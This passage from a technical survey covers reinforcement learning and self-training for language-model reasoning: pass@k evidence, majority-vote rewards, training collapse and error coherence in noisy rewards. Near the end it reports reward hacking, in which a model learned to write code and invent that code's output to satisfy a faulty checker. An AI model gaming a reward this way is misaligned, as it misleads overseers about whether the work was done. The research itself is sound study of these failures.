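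### The case that reinforcement learning only selects

If reward-driven training only makes existing solutions more likely, demonstrations must supply any solution the policy never produces. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training adds no new solutions, the original model should match the trained model's pass@k when k is large enough.

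Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that it catches up and then overtakes. The table shows their results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 821 held-out mathematics problems.

| GRPO training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
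| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt while slightly reducing the range of problems the model could solve at all. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the original model solved 23 and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, but when Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, they found valid reasoning for most of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer Qwen model, whose single-attempt score rose by 2.1 points while its score with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

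In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared the next tokens that a model and its reinforcement-trained version preferred when given the same partial solution. The two differed at only 1 to 4% of positions, mainly where the original model was uncertain. The trained model's choice was almost always among the original model's top five.

They also replaced the original model's choice with the trained model's at these positions, and the accuracy exactly matched that of the trained model. This result is less informative than it seems because, without random sampling, correcting nearly every disagreement reproduces the trained model's solution almost word for word.

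Their stronger evidence comes from a cheap substitute for reinforcement learning. They selected 50 problems that the model solved in some of 20 attempts but not in all, and trained on those attempts only at the uncertain positions. This raised the MATH-500 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for a version trained with GRPO on about 8,000 problems. The substitute cost $4, and the GRPO run cost an estimated $200. Training on only the correct attempts raised the score to 39.8%, so the wrong attempts accounted for about half of the gain, which agrees with Setlur and colleagues' findings.

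Small changes at each position can add up to a solution that the original model would hardly ever write. Suppose training changes 20 choices in a long solution, and the original model would have made each of them with probability 0.3. It would then make all 20 in about 3.5 of every 100 billion attempts. The finding that each choice was plausible therefore doesn't prove that the original model was likely to write the whole solution, though it may have been able to reach the same answer another way.

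### The case for new abilities

Yue and colleagues' results don't hold everywhere. Singh and colleagues found that their trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tested, and several experiments from 2026 had similar results, especially on tasks with many steps.

The clearest evidence comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of 300 test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. More attempts might have narrowed it further.

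Models that act over several turns show a similar advantage. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and the trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. Training excluded every question that the original model had failed sixteen times, yet the trained model could answer some of them, so practice on solvable inputs can raise p on inputs the model can't learn from directly. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, since Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds before the original model caught up. But in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), models trained with three different algorithms stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

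One plausible source of new ability is combining familiar steps:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models went on to solve problems with more numbers, using arrangements of steps that they had not met in training.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. On chains of three, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.
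- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen demonstrations of two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those demonstrations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training but mostly failed when a problem required two together. On most problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero.

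*Select and Improve* acknowledges that its result conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills without such demonstrations. The coverage formula may reconcile the two results. If a model solves each part 80% of the time and carries its answers forward, it completes a five-part chain about 33% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If it almost never carries an answer forward, p is close to zero however well it solves the parts.

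Both sides are therefore partly right. Reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems it previously could not solve in any practical number of attempts, mainly by extending or combining things it already does. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a method it never tries.

### Learning from a stronger model instead

Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's solutions, called distillation, can teach it methods it lacks. Yue and colleagues compared two models that both began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and the other with reinforcement learning. The distilled model beat the original at every number of attempts. The reinforcement-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of the original on AIME problems but fell behind when both had many attempts. The distilled and reinforcement-trained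 models came from different projects with different training data, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of a given budget.

Akgül and colleagues' results for smaller models suggest using both distillation and reinforcement learning. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 31.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.7% for the better of two reinforcement-trained Qwen models of the same size. The starting models differed, so this comparison is also rough. Further reinforcement learning raised the distilled model's average to 35.6% at best, while their more efficient method raised it to 40.1%.

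Distillation from a stronger model is most useful on problems where the student has no correct solution to imitate. Setlur and colleagues found that self-written solutions were better than a stronger model's, but they compared them on the same problems, all of which the small model could solve. When Singh and colleagues trained the smaller PaLM 2 on the larger one's solutions, it learned more than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

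### Which demonstrations are still worth buying?

By the same reasoning, demonstrations help most when they show something the policy almost never produces, and least when a reliable reward is available and the policy already handles the input some of the time.

Sometimes the model lacks only a format, such as writing out its working, which Raghavendra and colleagues' starting models often didn't do. If it lacks a method, it needs demonstrations of that method, such as the two-part chains in *Select and Improve*, though these can use simpler problems than the ones it will eventually solve. Missing knowledge probably takes the most demonstrations to supply. A reward can show that a Gujarati translation is wrong, but not which Gujarati word the model should have used, and each demonstration teaches only a few such words.

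A developer can look for these gaps by sampling from the policy before buying demonstrations. However, only a long run of failures is good evidence of a gap. A policy with a 4.6% chance of success on each attempt still fails 64 times in a row about 5% of the time, and it may need no demonstrations.

The demonstrations don't have to make the policy reliable. If they raise p, the probability that a single sample is good, from 0.0001 to 0.02, the policy still fails 98% of the time, but the chance that 16 samples include a good output rises from 0.16% to 28%. Training on rewards can then make the policy reliable.

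## How does self-training amplify a model's own errors?

Without an outside reward or checker, self-training can strengthen a mistake as easily as a correct answer.

Suppose a classifier sees a photograph of a dog and gives "cat" a probability of 60%. Self-training then runs in a loop:

1. The model labels the photograph "cat", its most probable answer.
2. Training treats this pseudo-label as true and raises the probability of "cat".
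3. The model labels the photograph again, now with more confidence, and training repeats step 2.

Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 60% when the animal is a dog, and then trains on "cat" as the label. If each round is one gradient step of size 1 on the log-odds of "cat", three rounds raise that probability to 69%, 75% and 80%. The calculation never uses the correct label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same loop in a language model that votes on its answers, where a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

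### Confirmation bias in image classification

Researchers call a model's amplification of its own errors during self-training confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. This overfitting makes the network more confident in its mistakes and more resistant to change.

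In one illustration, 1,000 points form two interlocking crescents, or "two moons", with only four labelled points in each. Separating the crescents requires a curved boundary, but plain pseudo-labelling produced a straight one.

They then measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network first trained on the labelled images alone, then labelled the others and updated those pseudo-labels after every pass through the data. Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies:

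- Mixup blends two images and their labels. If a training image is 70% one photograph and 30% another, its label is split in the same proportions, which makes the network less confident.
- A minimum number of labelled images in each batch keeps correct labels in view. With 500 labelled images and batches of 100, a batch would otherwise contain only about one.

The table gives the percentage of validation images that the network classified wrongly.

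| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| Both remedies | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

The remedies mattered most when labels were scarce. They also slowed the growth of the network's confidence in its wrong predictions. Adding still more labelled images to each batch didn't always help. With 500 labels, raising the minimum to 64 labelled images per batch increased the error from 13.7% to 19.4%.

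With further image distortions and dropout, the full method reached a test error of 8.8% using 500 labels, compared with 37.6% for supervised training with mixup on those 500 images alone. Pseudo-labels were therefore very useful once training limited the damage from the wrong ones. Plain pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ordinary supervised training, which had a test error of 43.6%, although that figure comes from different images and a slightly different set-up.

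### The push from a vote of three

Language models often self-train on a majority-vote reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) calculates how this reward changes a policy on a single problem with two possible answers. The policy answers correctly with probability p. It answers three times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1.

Let z be the log-odds of the right answer, or its logit, so that p = σ(z). A rewarded output pushes z up by an amount proportional to 1 − p if it is right, and down by an amount proportional to p if it is wrong. The expected push per output is therefore

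p(1 − p) · P(right answer wins | this output is right) − (1 − p)p · P(wrong answer wins | this output is wrong)

A right output loses the vote only if the other two are both wrong, so the first conditional probability is 1 − (1 − p)². By the same reasoning, the second is 1 − p². The difference between them is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which gives

expected push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

If p is 0.6, the push is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.048, and if p is 0.4, it is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048. Training therefore makes the first model more likely to give the right answer and the second more likely to give the wrong one. At exactly 0.5 the expected push is zero, but random differences between samples will soon give one answer a lead.

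With a reliable checker, the expected push would be p(1 − p), or +0.24 in both cases. The vote multiplies this by 2p − 1, the right answer's probability minus the wrong one's. The push shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1 but never changes direction, so it doesn't help a model recover once it strongly favours a wrong answer. Ding shows that GRPO's expected push for three samples is √2 times as large at every value of p, so it has the same direction.

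When a model choosing between two answers is usually wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. The right answer can win only through sampling luck, which matters less as the number of samples grows. If each sample has a probability p = 0.4 of being right, the right answer wins 35% of votes with three samples but only about 5% with 65. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for two answers. If p is at least γ below one half, the wrong answer wins a vote of m samples with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²).

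With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. But Wu, Tan and colleagues observed in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

### When similar inputs correct an error

In the calculation for a single problem, the wrong label can't be corrected because nothing contradicts it. In a larger pool, similar inputs with correct labels may contradict it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that self-training can then produce a classifier more accurate than the pseudo-labels it was trained on.

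They treat two images as neighbours if slightly altering each of them could produce the same image. Their result relies on three ideas:

- **Expansion:** any small group of images in a class has many neighbours in that class. If V is such a group and N(V) is its neighbourhood, then P(N(V)) ≥ min{ c · P(V), 1 }, where P is the share of the class and c is the expansion factor.
- **Separation:** small alterations rarely turn an image of one class into an image of another. The share of images for which they do is at most μ.
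- **Consistency:** training penalises the classifier for giving different labels to an image and its altered versions.

Suppose 2% of the images in a class have wrong pseudo-labels and c is 6. Those images and their neighbours make up at least 12% of the class, so at least 10% of the class consists of neighbours with correct pseudo-labels. A consistent classifier gives each image the same label as its neighbours. If it kept the errors, it would disagree with the correct pseudo-labels on at least 10% of the class, but if it corrected them, it would disagree with the pseudo-labels on only 2%. The classifier that best fits the pseudo-labels therefore corrects the errors.

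The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong and that the expansion factor is greater than 3. The error after self-training then satisfies

new error ≤ [ 2/(c − 1) ] · pseudo-label error + [ 2c/(c − 1) ] · μ

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/ā, where ā is the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. With c = 6, a pseudo-label error of 10% and μ = 0.1%, the new error is at most 4.24%. At c = 3, the factor multiplying the pseudo-label error is 1, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

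Whether self-training corrects errors therefore depends on where they lie. It can correct scattered mistakes because their neighbours are labelled correctly. But if a model mislabels every photograph of one unusual breed, and those photographs don't resemble photographs of other dogs, they have no correctly labelled neighbours and the errors remain. The theorem also describes the best possible classifier for this objective, which ordinary training may not find.

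The noise in He, Gu and colleagues' translation experiments played a similar role to the consistency penalty. It is harder to apply this account to mathematics problems, because changing a single number usually changes the answer.

### Large gains from majority votes

Majority-vote rewards nevertheless brought large gains in mathematics. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on benchmark questions without their answers, then tested them on the same questions. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, and the most frequent final answer became the pseudo-label. They then used GRPO to train the model on 32 of the solutions. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, and the other three benchmarks cover mathematics.

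| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When trained on its own majority-vote answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored nearly as well on MATH-500 as when trained on the true answers. Single attempts after training also beat the starting model's majority vote, by more than 20 points in one AMC experiment with a smaller model. The model could not have exceeded its original majority vote if training had only taught it to reproduce those answers. Zuo and colleagues explain that the majority vote is recomputed as the model improves, so the pseudo-labels improve too.

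They also credit what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. This was possible because the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the true answer is 7, and of 20 solutions, three give 5, one gives 7 and 16 give different wrong answers. The vote picks 5, so it wrongly rewards three solutions and fails to reward the correct one. It rightly gives the other 16 no reward, so 80% of the rewards are accurate.

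That percentage overstates how much the rewards help. In the example, GRPO gives each solution ending in 5 an advantage of +2.38 and every other solution, including the correct one, −0.42, so training still moves the model towards 5. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the vote was right on 37% of questions, while single attempts were right 12.9% of the time. Training raised the accuracy of single attempts to 40.2%, close to that of the first votes.

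Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were correct. The gain was 45 points on the easiest problems but 17 on the hardest, where missing knowledge matters more.

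### Why rewards based on confidence sharpen the model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied whether such gains continue with more training when the rewards come entirely from the model's own votes or confidence. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Let pₖ be the total probability, after k rounds, of outputs that end in the majority answer. Suppose each round fully optimises the usual objective, with the KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of that round. Then

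pₖ₊₁ = pₖ e^(1/β) / ( pₖ e^(1/β) + 1 − pₖ )

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct.

Real training takes only a small step in each round, so He, Zuo and colleagues assume that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that every update raises its probability, pₖ. By their theorem, pₖ then converges to 1, and the remaining gap is multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. The final policy is the starting policy with every output that ends in a different answer removed.

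The second assumption seems too weak for the full result, because a probability can rise in every round and still level off below 1. The stated speed is also a better fit for rounds that reach the optimum than for small steps. The first assumption can fail too, since training on one problem can change the vote on another. The theorem is therefore most useful as a description of which way the reward pushes the model on each problem. He, Zuo and colleagues extend the analysis to other confidence-based rewards.

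In one set of experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained separately on each of 25 problems and rewarded for outputs to which it gave high probability. On 22 of the problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

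On about 17,000 mathematics problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with the true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, a failure known as collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues tuned the settings for five rewards and found that performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

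| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
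| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from how each reward is calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 35% for ten tokens but only 0.003% for 100, so a short answer scores higher. Averaging removes that advantage, but repeating a predictable phrase many times then raises the average.

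The majority vote avoids these problems because it uses only final answers. But in an extreme case, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem would earn the full reward.

### Why small input pools lasted longer

He, Zuo and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, always training for 600 steps. Performance stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and found the same contrast each time. Training on the 40 problems of a 2023 AMC test was also stable, which helps to explain why TTRL worked on small benchmarks.

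Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, a modest difference given how different the outcomes were. Another likely reason is that in a small pool, the outputs for each problem soon all agree, and the problem then no longer affects GRPO training. A large pool still has problems whose outputs disagree, and Ding argues that the effects of these problems add up in the parameters they share.

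Training on small pools of problems was stable even when the labels were wrong. In one run, He, Zuo and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the most frequent answer was still wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on two other mathematics benchmarks had improved. The pseudo-labels could hardly have taught the model any correct mathematics, so the gain probably came from better-formatted answers and from greater confidence on other problems, where the model's most frequent answer was already right.

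### The collapse step as a test of the starting model

Because nearly every run eventually collapses, He, Zuo and colleagues assess the starting model by how long it takes to collapse. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with the true answers, falls below 1%. Reward accuracy can fall that low only if the model gives almost unanimous wrong answers to nearly every problem. The "lucky hits" have then disappeared, because the wrong answers now match each other and nearly all of them earn the reward.

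Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from reinforcement learning with true answers. With settings that speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring collapse this way used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on the true answers, and the step of collapse predicted the gains better than pass@k did.

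He, Zuo and colleagues say that their test needs no true answers, but their definition of reward accuracy depends on true answers. A developer could perhaps detect collapse in another way, such as watching for the same answer to many different problems, but that would be a different test. Seven models are also too few to show how well their test works in general.

Models already trained on demonstrations lasted longer under self-training. A base Llama model with eight billion parameters failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on demonstrations improved at first and collapsed later. Among the Qwen models, reward accuracy fell to almost zero by step 200 for a base model but stayed above 80% for one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Besides providing coverage, demonstrations may therefore make the model's own votes safer to train on.

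Self-training was also more stable when the model checked its outputs instead of counting votes. He, Zuo and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic, which is another example of the generation-verification gap. The accuracy of the model's judgements fell at first, as the policy learned to exploit them, then recovered and stayed above 50% while the true success rate kept rising. However, the base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

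### Unanimous votes for wrong answers

The risk of amplifying errors is greatest on problems that the model almost never solves. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8% per attempt. Its majority votes were almost all wrong from the start. During training, the average share of outputs that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

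*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify errors when the consensus is weak. In this run the consensus became very strong and was still wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside evidence, because a confident mistake produces the same votes as a confident correct answer.

They also ran the TTRL method on several models and benchmarks, and reported accuracy at the end of training instead of at the best checkpoint. "Collapsed" marks runs that failed before the end.

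| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 2.9 → 3.3 | 7.4 → 13.3 | 12.2 → 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.8 → collapsed | 0.3 → collapsed | 6.1 → 17.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 22.0 → 33.6 | 18.5 → 29.9 | 43.1 → 52.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 74.0 → 79.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 34.3 → 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 1,351 | 39.5 → 10.9 | 43.5 → collapsed | 72.4 → 76.1 |

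The two smaller models started with accuracy near zero on AIME 2025, so it could barely fall. The damage was much greater on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, where the smallest model's accuracy fell by nearly 29 points. That was also the largest pool, which fits the finding that large pools are riskier. The seven-billion-parameter model started with 72% accuracy on the same questions and improved.

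The AIME 2025 failures show that a small pool is not always safe, at least for accuracy on the training problems. He, Zuo and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on other problems, where a model can improve even while it becomes certain of 32 wrong answers. In test-time training, the pool contains the problems the developer wants solved, so a wrong majority answer harms accuracy on those problems.

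## When do wrong self-made labels cancel out, and when do they add up?

Training on majority votes can come close to training on true answers even when many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compiled eight comparisons from three earlier projects. In these comparisons, training on votes produced 55% to 111% of the gain from training on true answers. The two highest figures come from TTRL, which trained on the test questions.

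Zuo and colleagues found that a model's majority answers also improved with training, from 66.4% to 85.2% correct on MATH-500. The earlier calculation for a single problem can't explain this, because there the vote only strengthens whichever answer is already the most frequent. Wilson and colleagues saw similar improvements on problems that the model never trained on. Of 66 hard problems on which the starting model's vote was wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct vote after 20 training steps, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. Something learned on one problem must therefore have helped on others.

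### One wrong vote in a large batch

At each training step, GRPO adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and applies the sum to parameters that all the problems share. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the resulting change in a problem's output came from that problem's own gradient.

A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem in any one step. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, included 76 problems that had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct solution. By one estimate, the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems, because of what the model learned from the rest of the batch. The overall effect of many wrong votes depends on whether their errors push the parameters in the same direction, a property called error coherence.

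### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_true be the update that a batch would produce with true answers, and G_vote the update it produces with votes. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

Here E is at right angles to G_true. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, and it measures how far the votes push the model sideways. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is

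cos = (1 − β) / √( (1 − β)² + R² )

How R changes with the batch size depends on how vectors add. If B gradients have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, then

(length of their sum)² = B s² [ 1 + (B − 1)ρ ]

With ρ = 0, the gradients have nothing in common and the length of their sum grows only as √B, like the distance covered by a random walk. With a positive ρ, it eventually grows in proportion to B. Applying this to both the errors and the true gradients gives

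R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [ 1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e ] / [ 1 + (B − 1)ρ_g ]

where ε is the share of problems with wrong votes. The typical lengths of an error and of a true gradient are s_e and s_g, and their average alignments are ρ_e and ρ_g. Error coherence is ρ_e.

Suppose half the votes are wrong, the errors are as large as the true gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. The table gives the misdirection R for errors that aren't aligned with each other (ρ_e = 0) and for errors that are as aligned with each other as the true gradients are (ρ_e = 0.02).

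| Errors | 16 problems | 1,024 problems | Unlimited batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Shared | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Random and shared errors do almost the same damage in a small batch. In a large batch, the random errors mostly cancel, while the shared errors grow as fast as the true signal. With 1,024 problems, random errors would give a misdirection of only 0.20 even if 90% of the votes were wrong.

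But the formula for R doesn't limit how much the update can shrink. If each solution's reward flips at random with probability ε, the average update is (1 − 2ε) G_true. A 30% flip rate leaves 40% of the true update. At 50%, the average update is zero, so the model has nothing to learn from even though the errors cancel perfectly.

### How closely the votes match true answers

To compare rewards on identical samples, Wilson and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each problem and stored a compressed gradient for each solution. The update under any reward is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could calculate it without sampling again.

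Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different problems, since most of each gradient is specific to its problem. They corrected for this by splitting the problems into halves and calculating

c = X / √(YZ)

X is the cosine between a vote-based update on one half and a true-answer update on the other. Y is the cosine between two true-answer updates, and Z is the cosine between two vote-based updates. The result estimates how closely the two kinds of update would agree if the batch were unlimited, though sampling error can push it slightly above 1. The table shows the results before any training.

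| Model | True against true (Y) | Votes against true (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

For all five models, the gradients from the votes and from the true answers pointed in the same direction, to within measurement error. The errors were also as incoherent as the theory requires. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems where the vote was wrong, the average alignment was 0.0002 between errors, 0.0066 between true gradients, and 0.0007 between gradients from random rewards.

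These comparisons leave out problems that the model always solved or always failed, because true answers give GRPO no update on them. That excluded 92 of the 256 problems in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch, although votes can still update the model on such problems. Including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, while the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985. The results are therefore weak evidence about pools like AIME 2025, where a weak model solves almost nothing and true answers give almost no update for the votes to match.

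Part of what the true gradients have in common may be a push toward readable answers. In the run with true answers, the share of solutions with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps, while the share of problems with a correct majority answer stayed at about 34%. An unreadable answer gets no reward whether answers are scored against the true answer or the majority vote, so a model can learn to finish its answers just as well from votes as from true answers.

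An experiment by He, Zuo and colleagues also suggests that rewarding wrong solutions can teach a model something useful. They trained a model with a confidence-based reward on one problem at a time, using six problems on which the highest-scoring solution was usually wrong. In each case, the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The batch contained no other problems to cancel the error, so the improvement must have come from training on solutions that were usually wrong.

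### Equal numbers of errors, with and without a pattern

The clearest test of error coherence changes the pattern of errors while keeping their number fixed. Wilson and colleagues started from the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's solutions and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule. The rule marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct, which favours short solutions on every problem. The table gives the corrected cosine between the update from the flipped rewards and the true update.

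| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random did not change the direction of the update, although the value at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. Flipping the same share of labels by the length rule eventually turned the update away from the true one. The other models showed the same difference.

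A learned reward model scored 0.982 (interval 0.974 to 0.991), which is measurably short of the true direction. The votes showed no measurable shortfall. Wilson and colleagues attribute the reward model's error to a bias toward certain kinds of response on every problem, which adding more inputs does not average out. The error is small, an angle of about 11 degrees, but they measured it before the policy had trained on the reward model, and it can grow once the policy does.

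The harm depends on the size of the errors as well as their coherence. The length rule did far more damage than the reward model, even though its errors had a slightly lower average alignment (0.042 to 0.048, compared with 0.054). Any part of a shared error that lies along the true update changes only the shrinkage.

Full training runs broadly support the distinction between random and shared errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. One of these studies, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors in the checker only delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate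 checker. The model had learned to write code and make up the code's output.

Shared errors are sometimes less harmful. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. A model can avoid consistent wrong rejections by changing how it writes, whereas consistent wrong acceptances let it earn reward without solving the problem.

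Random errors are not always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama 3.1 8B run that collapsed with 30% random flips, although theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy under a fixed training budget or a KL penalty.

In another result from the review, training on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. This seems to conflict with the idea that a model's own errors cancel. One reason may be that the labels stayed fixed as the model changed. Wilson and colleagues compared votes from the current model with votes from a frozen copy of the starting model. After 20 steps, the frozen votes were almost as accurate as the current ones (right on 33% of problems, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true update, compared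 with 98% for the current votes.

### Where training on true answers pulls ahead

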